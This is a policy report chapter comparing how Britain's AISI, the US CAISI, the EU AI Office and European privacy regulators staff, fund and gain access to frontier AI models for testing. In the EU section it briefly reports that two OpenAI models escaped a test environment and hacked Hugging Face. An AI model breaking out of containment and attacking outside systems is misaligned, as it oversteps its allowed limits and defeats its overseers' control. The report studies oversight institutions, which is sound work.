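Until the end of September 2026, AISI's shortest route to a decision was through Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She could take her testers' results to the prime minister without a submission going up through a department. She had also helped build the team that produced those results, whereas a seconded adviser elsewhere in government has to rely on colleagues for the science.

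Combining the jobs also had drawbacks. An adviser who helps run a laboratory is badly placed to tell the prime minister that its findings are weak or its budget is too large. Leung also advised on both promoting AI and its dangers. When she stepped down, Narayan credited her with setting up AI Growth Zones and with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine.

Jade Leung gave up both her full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had not yet chosen her successor as the prime minister's adviser. Someone from outside AISI could be more independent of it but would know its work less well.

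AISI also had a link to the intelligence agencies. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director, Transformer reported. His appointment was also short-lived, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors.

AISI's link with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, depends less on any one person. AISI's cyber team lists the NCSC among its partners, and Kyle said the institute was building on the centre's expertise. The division of work is sensible because AISI can measure how well a model attacks a network, and the NCSC can warn the people who run real networks.

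The prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Narayan also works from the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet. Burnham told the Commons that this had raised the level of discussion about AI in government.

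The White House's plan to move senior CAISI officials closer to the president has the same logic and carries the same risk that political staff will pressure the testers. AISI can still publish, a protection CAISI currently lacks. Officials who wanted to soften an AISI result would have to do it before publication or explain why a report never appeared.

### Looking for a decision that AISI changed

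There is no clear public example of an AISI finding that changed a British government decision. DSIT's most senior official, the permanent secretary Emran Mian, summed up the institute's year in the annual report by listing the models tested, a report on trends in frontier AI, the access agreements, the staff and the Inspect platform. He didn't name a law, warning or restriction that changed because of them. Transformer describes AISI as more influential across government than CAISI and as feeding into regulatory regimes, but gives no example.

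The nearest candidate is the response to the Mythos preview in April 2026. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Narayan announced AISI had tested the model and found it more capable at cyberattacks than any other it had evaluated. The announcement came shortly before finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury were due to discuss the threat to banks. The testers had access to the model, worked quickly and published their findings.

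But the test doesn't seem to have prompted the meeting. Anthropic had already limited the preview because of its hacking ability. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were in talks with the NCSC about weaknesses in critical systems. American officials also called in bank chiefs over the same model, so British regulators would very likely have acted without AISI. AISI's result may have made them take the threat more seriously, but neither account describes a decision that depended on it.

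The October spending announcement is another possibility. Besides the money for AISI, the Treasury promised £165 million for defence against biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI's testers work on both dangers. But the Treasury didn't present the spending as a response to any test result, and the security services or the NCSC could have made the same case for it.

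AISI has had a more visible effect on the companies. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked with both AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. A developer that learns of a hole in its safeguards can close it before launch without a new law, and the public would benefit even if no minister read the test report.

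The British government also makes fewer decisions about frontier models that AISI could influence. American companies make most of the leading models, and the US government issued the export order of June 2026. British ministers mainly decide whether to legislate, how to warn banks and other essential services, what to fund and what to ask of other countries. Expertise may affect these choices slowly, in the way Carol Weiss described, by changing what ministers think the problem is. Years of AISI briefings may have influenced Narayan's speeches about loss of human control, though outsiders cannot tell.

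On 29 November the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham's office published the four-page letter the next day. The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten called it ominous and linked it to a breakthrough that had sped up AI development and whose makers risked losing control (Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*). It's too early to judge how the government will respond. Because the letter is public, anyone can compare its advice with the government's next decision, which isn't possible with anything Leung told the prime minister in private.

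### AISI and CAISI compared

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. These ratios date from the summer, before Healey promised the extra £120 million.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding in 2026 | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Work completed | More than 30 models tested by the 2026 annual report | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
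| Credit in the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several vulnerabilities | None |
| Publishing model assessments | Continues | Officials ordered a pause in June 2026 |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

The two totals for completed work are similar but count different things. CAISI's 40 evaluations might cover far fewer than 40 models, because testers can run several on one model. The evaluations could also be smaller than AISI's.

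The credits in the safety documents are better evidence, because companies have no obvious reason to advertise holes in their own safeguards, or to favour a British agency over an American one when they do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the US government to be able to do what AISI does. Still, companies choose what goes in these documents. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so some of what CAISI learned could have reached a developer through AISI. The joint work in 2025 shows that CAISI was contributing to safeguards then.

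More staff and computing time would be enough to explain most of AISI's lead, even if its people are no better. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. A tester with a larger budget can give a model more attempts at each task and spend longer trying to break a safeguard, and both raise the chance of finding something.

AISI has ministers' attention but depends on foreign companies for everything it tests, whereas CAISI belongs to the government that controls exports of American models. Even so, officials mostly bypassed CAISI when deciding on those exports.

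### The model AISI didn't get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

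British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the episode was a loss for safety in general because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

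The government avoided criticising Anthropic. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. One refusal among more than 30 models doesn't prove a trend. Anthropic may have had a particular reason, such as a tight schedule or advice from the US government.

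But the refusal showed how quickly AISI could lose its usefulness. Its money and staff couldn't get it a model that the developer didn't want to hand over. The American export order in June raised the same problem. It covered every foreign national, so on its wording AISI's British testers would have lost access too. Without early access, AISI could still test models once they were on sale, but that wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't sell to the public.

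### No law on frontier models

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, and no British law gives developers a reason to offer one. Ministers have instead relied on existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority or the Information Commissioner, to police the uses of AI in their own fields. The government promised in the House of Lords that this regulation "will be informed by the AISI findings", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. This arrangement covers a bank's use of a chatbot better than a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities, which no single regulator is responsible for.

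Pressure to legislate grew in 2026. After an incident raised doubts about developers' ability to contain their systems, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted an international treaty on the safe development of superintelligence instead.

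The following month, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's laws to protect child workers achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue for expert institutions, and announced that AISI would help shape technical standards for AI.

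The comparison is less flattering to AISI than Narayan intended, because the four inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI's hundred experts do not. If AISI's staff find that a model is dangerous, they can only tell people.

A law requiring tests before release would fix part of this, because no company could gain a few weeks on its rivals by skipping AISI. But it would work only on companies that want to do business in Britain, and a developer facing strict rules might delay its British launch, leaving AISI's access no better than before. Companies now show AISI's testers more than a published product, partly because the testers can't punish them for what they find. If AISI became an inspector, companies might give it only the access that the law required.

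Members of Parliament currently have trouble scrutinising AISI. In September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that when it asked the institute for a date to meet MPs, the institute offered one during the party conference recess, when they would be away. The committee wrote that this was not how it expected public institutions to work with Parliament. The dispute was minor, but an institute that relies on private access to ministers also has to answer questions from Parliament.

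### The rest of the civil service

The rest of the civil service has been much worse at hiring technical staff. In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies about AI. Of the 87 that replied, 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent described skills as a barrier to adopting it (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (PAC), which examines the NAO's findings, reported in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that about half the jobs advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled.

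That figure describes advertised jobs, so it doesn't mean that half of all digital posts are empty. It does suggest that good candidates could get better terms outside these departments, a problem that AISI's allowance solves for a hundred people.

DSIT was late with most of the committee's recommendations. In a letter of 18 May 2026, Mian gave new dates for five of them, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

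- DSIT had promised to measure the cost of outdated computer systems, and to track the money for replacing them, by January 2026. Both slipped to the autumn.
- Better arrangements for buying AI slipped from January to September. By May the main purchasing system gave departments access to 598 suppliers, about 85 per cent of them small or medium-sized firms.
- Two measures to put digital leadership on departments' boards and into their annual reports slipped from June to December.

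Mian blamed reorganisation, the time it took to find staff for the work, and the need to fit the changes into other government plans. He reported that one recommendation, for an update on how the government would close its skills gap, was complete. The committee wrote back about it on 16 June.

His reply of 14 July gave more detail. The government wants its digital, data and cyber profession to grow from about 5 per cent of the civil service to 10 per cent by 2030. Mian (2026) promised a plan for growth in digital and AI skills but admitted, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts". So officials had set a target for the number of digital staff without knowing how many of them would need to understand AI. Mian's department also listed a failure to build enough digital skills among its ten principal risks for the year.

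The civil service employs roughly half a million people, so if its size stays the same, the target means finding about 25,000 more digital staff in four years. Departments could also meet it without adding any engineers, by shrinking the rest of the workforce or moving existing jobs into the profession. Mian said he would also watch other measures, including recruitment and retention in priority AI jobs and the use of temporary contractors. These measures will be more informative than the overall share of digital staff.

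His plans for 2026–27 include a strategy for the digital workforce, reforms to specialist pay, retraining for civil servants who want to move into AI, and a scheme for software developers returning to work after a long break. Pay reform probably matters most, because training people helps little if private employers then offer them twice the money.

Within days of Mian's letter, Burnham broke up the department. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that responsibility for AI adoption across the civil service went to the Cabinet Office, while digital transformation went to the culture department. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned that moving responsibilities again would create uncertainty and loss of focus. DSIT had struggled to recruit for senior digital posts when it took on digital government, and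 had only just settled down.

### The case for a new body

Supporters of new institutes argue that existing agencies lacked frontier AI skills and couldn't pay for them. The claim about pay is well supported. Even at AISI's top level the base salary is £74,605, and a post that needs a £70,395 allowance on top of that could not realistically have been filled on ordinary pay.

GCHQ employed a chief AI officer, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knew a great deal about hacking, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited skilled staff from the intelligence agencies. But no agency had a team that could test the same model for cyberattack capabilities, help with biological weapons and attempts to escape human control.

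Neither half proves that the government needed a new organisation, because it could have given the NCSC the same allowance and told it to hire biologists and machine learning researchers. If Mian's pay reforms succeed, more departments will be able to compete for specialists, which will further weaken the argument from pay.

A better argument for a separate body is that AISI can be open. It publishes its methods and many of its results, shares its software and works closely with academics. All of this would be harder for an arm of an intelligence agency, as the secrecy around the NSA's classified test shows. Some researchers who would refuse to work for a spy agency will work for AISI. A body with one job is also less likely to drop frontier testing when something more urgent comes up.

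The main objection to AISI is that it draws talent and attention away from the rest of government. The talent objection is weak for most of government, because AISI has only about 100 technical staff, while other departments need thousands of digital people, mostly for jobs that wouldn't tempt a researcher from OpenAI. If AISI closed, few of its staff would take a job at a benefits office on half the pay. The loss is more serious for the intelligence agencies, whose AI specialists are scarce and qualified for the same work. The number of AISI staff who came from other public bodies would settle the point, but AISI doesn't publish it.

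The complaint about attention is harder to dismiss. Ministers often mention the institute, and Healey found £120 million more for it while departments were still waiting for a workforce strategy and pay reforms. Testing a famous AI model also attracts more news coverage than replacing an old payments system. But the reasons Mian gave for the delays didn't involve the institute, and the civil service had trouble recruiting before it existed. Scrapping it would save £66 million a year, or about £2,600 for each of the 25,000 extra digital staff the government wants.

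AISI could do more to help other departments. They could use its Inspect platform to check the AI products they buy, and some of its testers could spend a few months with a department that is writing a contract. Departments could also second staff to AISI, which would teach the institute how models behave on real government work. American purchasing agencies have this knowledge, but CAISI mostly lacks it. Until July 2026, DSIT housed both the testers and the people who build AI tools for civil servants, so such exchanges were easier to arrange than they will be now.

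## The European Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre

Unlike Britain's AISI, the European Commission's AI Office can legally require a developer to change a frontier model, but it has far fewer testers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The unit in charge of evaluations had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

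### Who supervises what

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Legislators first meant it to cover particular uses of AI, but they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most advanced models must also reduce risks of large-scale harm. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

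The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities chosen by each member state supervise most products and services that use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI used by EU institutions.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore oversees a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority usually oversees a travel agent's chatbot running on the same model. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive systems whoever makes them, including AI in critical infrastructure, the courts, policing and border control.

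The amendment also gave the Office a lot of work that has little to do with frontier models. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, it must reply within four months. It is responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, though the law requires the Commission to contract those checks out to approved testing bodies. The Office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a "sandbox" where companies can test new systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Office has some time to prepare.

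The obligations on model makers began a year before the Office could enforce them. The Office spent that year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, and these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers when they aren't enough.

Beginning this way makes sense because engineers may speak more freely in a technical meeting than in a formal investigation, and formal action risks a trade dispute. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

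But outsiders can't see what the dialogues achieve. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI may have told the Office privately without Benifei knowing.

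*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December) reports that the Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, which uses that term for requests about AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Separate provisions govern requests about models, so the letters to model makers may carry more legal force than their title suggests.

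### The Commission's experts

The AI Office both promotes and regulates AI. It is part of the Commission's directorate for digital policy, and its six units include one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" as well as units for safety and for regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told an MEP that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

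The AI Office's safety and regulation units together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so about half the Office works on other things. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two early rounds of hiring.

| Staff | Whom the figure covers | Date | Source |
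|---|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Whole AI Office, all types of post | Mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 71 | Safety and regulation units together | Start of enforcement, 2026 | Politis |
| Over 40 | Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | Unit that evaluates models | July 2026 | Stan |
| 27 | Technology specialists hired in two early rounds | 2024 | Transformer |
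| About 40 | New contract posts in the safety and regulation units | Expected during 2027 | Politis |

The figures of 36 and "over 40" probably describe the same unit. Some people may have left between the two counts, or one count may include staff on loan.

None of these figures gives the number of lawyers or programme managers. Virkkunen's answer implies that the safety unit has at least 21 technical people and possibly closer to 40, compared with more than 100 at AISI. Some of those in the safety unit may be network security experts who have never tested an AI model.

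The specialists' backgrounds could also affect which risks the Office pursues. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. A unit full of cybersecurity experts will find it easier to build a hacking test than to work out whether a model discriminates against certain job applicants.

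The planned contract posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, according to the news site Forkast. Only the technology specialists would clearly add to the number of testers. Forkast expects a total of about 165 staff, apparently based on an older count of 125. The total would be about 180 using Virkkunen's figure.

The Commission has had difficulty recruiting because it competes with private employers for a small number of specialists and normally hires only EU citizens. Transformer noted that the Commission had still attracted some leading researchers, including the safety unit's first member of staff, Jan Brauner, who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

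The AI Office can also turn to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, whose researchers are not part of the Office's headcount. The JRC's AI Watch project has tracked how member states carry out their AI strategies. An EU Reporter article calls the centre's research "fundamental" to EU policy on AI, but that is hard to check without comparing a particular finding with the rule it influenced.

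The JRC houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The centre's staff study how platforms' algorithms decide what people see. This work is very different from testing whether a model can break into a network, but both require staff to find out how a company's system behaves and record the results well enough to withstand an appeal. The centre has become more relevant since the Omnibus, because the AI Office now supervises AI built into the same platforms.

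Other expertise comes from outside the Commission. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises both the Office and national authorities, and can formally alert the Office to a model it suspects of posing an EU-wide risk. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office has also invited contractors to bid to provide technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

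### Parliament's complaints and the missing audit

MEPs have been complaining about the Office's size almost since it opened. About half a year before the model rules first applied, the German MEP Axel Voss counted some 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and wanted more than 200. He argued that Britain's AISI had five times the EU's capacity, but he was comparing AISI's entire staff with part of the Office's. The Office's staff has since grown by well over half. In August 2026 Voss was still worried about the Office's "lack of capacities", and told Bertuzzi that it should follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators rather than "niche concerns".

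Parliament used the Omnibus to press for more money, and adopted the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) described the result as a commitment by the Commission to provide adequate people, funding and technical resources. The law is weaker than that, because it entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It sets no minimum, so whoever negotiates the EU budget can still decide what counts as adequate.

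The EU's auditors have provided much less evidence. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors reported on the Commission's plans for AI investment. It found that the Commission's coordination with member states had only "limited effects", because it lacked the necessary governance tools and information. But the audit did not cover the AI Act. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) promised to give the new AI Office "the necessary resources and technical competence" to coordinate more actively.

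Neither set of auditors has yet published a check on whether the Commission kept that promise. The European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) lists 29 audits that its internal auditors completed in 2025, and none covers the AI Office. It also shows that some recommendations from an earlier audit of how the Commission assesses its staffing needs were still open. The EU therefore has no equivalent of GAO's audit of AI staffing at the US tax agency. Public knowledge of the Office's capacity comes mainly from journalists and the Commission's answers to MEPs.

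### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts have already done one large technical job for the Office by drafting a voluntary code of practice. The Commission requested the code to explain how a company should assess a systemic risk, because the AI Act is vague about this. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and more than a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and other participants commented. The Commission's staff organised the work, but it is hard to tell how much its scientists contributed because the experts signed the result.

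The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The Commission released the final version in July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models.

The list of risks changed most noticeably. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. In the final code, companies must always assess four risks:

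- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The drafters also reduced the number of commitments from 18 in March to 12 in July, partly by merging them.

The drafts record the changes but not who persuaded the drafters to make them. Discrimination may have moved for a technical reason, because the experts thought it fitted badly with tests of a model's capabilities, or because companies objected. Lazaro Cabrera's warning about the Commission's priorities comes from the same disagreement.

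The code does fairly well on the report's four questions. The Commission asked the experts before it settled the rules, and outsiders can compare the drafts with the final text. The experts could write general methods without testing a particular model. The Commission endorsed the result, and most leading Western developers signed, although Meta did not. Developers had a practical reason to sign, since the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the law.

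### Getting access to Mythos

The Office's power over models faced its first serious test before that power legally existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited preview of Claude Mythos, mainly for American organisations. The Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, was already voluntarily sharing its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office.

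In May, thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a parliamentary meeting about the model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

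Anthropic then chose ENISA over the AI Office. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting key organisations try Mythos before a wider release. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* attributed some of the remaining delay to European officials, who still had to set up secure arrangements for using the model. The US then issued an export order on 12 June. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that, a day after Washington lifted the last of the order, the Commission confirmed that the offer had still not led to access.

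ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency has. A version with stricter safeguards could refuse requests that another version would carry out, which would make the model look less dangerous in testing.

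The Next Web was generous in calling this one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was designed to create. The Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate models, whereas ENISA obtained Mythos through a voluntary agreement. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers made any difference. Project Glasswing also exists to help defenders repair their software. ENISA could use it to warn hospitals about a flaw without checking whether Anthropic had met its legal duties.

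The Office might also have faced a legal problem if it had demanded access to the model. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Anthropic never made Mythos generally available, so it could have argued that a limited programme for selected partners didn't count as placing it on the market. Regnier evidently thought the Office could get access anyway, but no public decision has settled the question.

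The Office can therefore test some leading models. It had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and since August it has been able to demand access to models on sale in Europe. There is no public account of it testing Mythos, which AISI tested in April. But AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed that voluntary access depends on the company, whether or not the requesting agency's government has enforcement powers.

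Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, told MEPs that a new EU plan on cybersecurity and AI offered a "blueprint" for organising access to models, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. With a standing arrangement, the Commission would not have to negotiate access to each model separately. The arrangement would help most if it settled the practical questions that slowed ENISA down, such as where the model runs and who may log in.

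### Outside experts in place of staff

Bertuzzi reported that the Commission plans to make up for its small staff with the scientific panel and a pool of specialist AI safety firms. This makes sense because a team of 36 cannot be expert in pathogens, network security and psychological manipulation at once, and a contractor can supply a virologist for three months without the Commission having to hire one permanently. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate models on its behalf. A group of outsiders also wrote the code of practice, a detailed technical document, in less than a year.

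Testing a model is harder to outsource than writing a code of practice, though. A contractor needs a specification, and only someone who understands evaluations can write a good one. US veterans' officials had a similar problem when scoring bids. The Office also needs someone who can tell when a contractor's reassuring result comes from giving the model too few attempts.

Qualified firms are also scarce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own safety unit. The code of practice increases demand for them by expecting companies to use outside evaluators for many of their most advanced models, though a company that searches and finds nobody qualified may proceed without one. The same few firms could therefore work for both the regulator and the companies it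 regulates, and a firm hoping for a future contract from OpenAI has a reason to assess its models leniently. Panel members must be independent of AI providers, which reduces that problem but excludes many of the people with the most recent experience.

The panel also started late, holding its first meeting in the summer of 2026, about a year after the model rules took effect. Members with other jobs can review a method or warn about a danger, but they can't work full-time for a month on a new model. Tenders also take time, and a contract has to let the Office change the tests as new models appear. FEMA's contract lacked that kind of flexibility.

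Contractors also can't defend the Office's decisions. If the Office restricts a model, the company can challenge the restriction in the EU's courts and have its best engineers dispute the test behind it. Officials who can't explain the evidence themselves will struggle to respond, and may settle for a weaker measure.

Panels and contractors can therefore usefully add to a capable team, but they are a poor substitute for one. It is less clear how big that team should be. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. If the Commission fills all 40 contract posts and nobody leaves, the safety and regulation units will have about 111 people, including lawyers and staff who work on other parts of the Act. AISI's record suggests that around 100 technical staff with a large computing budget can test most leading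 models, but AISI doesn't have to bring legal cases.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that the Office must be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities in-house, without relying on developers' statements. Its concern was partly open-weight models, which keep circulating whatever legal duties their developers have in Europe. Anyone can download the weights, so the Office could test a new Chinese open-weight model on the day it came out without asking the developer, provided it had the computers and enough of its own staff to run the tests.

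## Data protection authorities and who supervises AI

Europe's data protection authorities have been able to stop companies from using personal data since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect. They can also inspect a company's files and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Developers train chatbots on web pages that contain names and other personal details, so the GDPR covered them before the EU had written any rules for AI models. The AI Office has had the power to make a developer change a model only since August 2026.

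### Engineers at the privacy regulators

France's authority, the CNIL, already employed engineers alongside its lawyers when it announced a five-person AI department in January 2023. The department has since advised developers on questions such as when they may lawfully collect training data. It was far smaller than AISI, but interpreting the law and helping with cases takes fewer people than attacking models.

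The Dutch data protection authority learned about algorithms by investigating a scandal over childcare benefits. In 2020 it found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that flagged claims as risky, and in 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million. In 2023 it opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms and look for risks that concern several regulators. The government planned to give the unit €1 million in its first year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026.

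If that plan held, the unit gets about 6 per cent of the authority's 2026 budget of €59.9 million. The authority's budget will fall to €56.8 million in 2027 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). Meanwhile, it received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before (Van Trigt, 2026, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*). Its managers may be tempted to use the technologists on ordinary complaints. The authority still takes on AI cases of its own choosing, and in October it warned about debt collectors' growing use of algorithms (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*).

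Britain's Information Commissioner published guidance on AI in 2020, part of it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap because the company might not have properly assessed the risks to children from a chatbot it had added to Snapchat, which was built on OpenAI's technology. Snap did a fuller assessment and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The investigation was about whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, which staff could judge without measuring what the underlying model could do.

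### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's authority, the Garante, moved faster than the others. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). The Garante opened an investigation on 30 March (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*) and imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on ChatGPT (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). OpenAI blocked Italian users and let them back in about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to training, and an age check.

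Three years before the US order against Anthropic, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, caused OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT throughout the country. The Garante asked whether OpenAI had a legal ground for using people's data and whether it had told them about it. A lawyer can largely answer both questions from documents, so the Garante didn't need to test the model.

In January 2025 Italy's Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, two days after asking them for information. The companies had replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The order targeted the chatbot service and could not stop people in Italy from running DeepSeek's open-weight models, which they could do without sending any data to China. More recently the Garante restricted Clothoff, an app run from the British Virgin Islands that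 generates fake nude images of real people, and worked to keep mass-scraped data out of AI training, according to Garante Privacy (2026).

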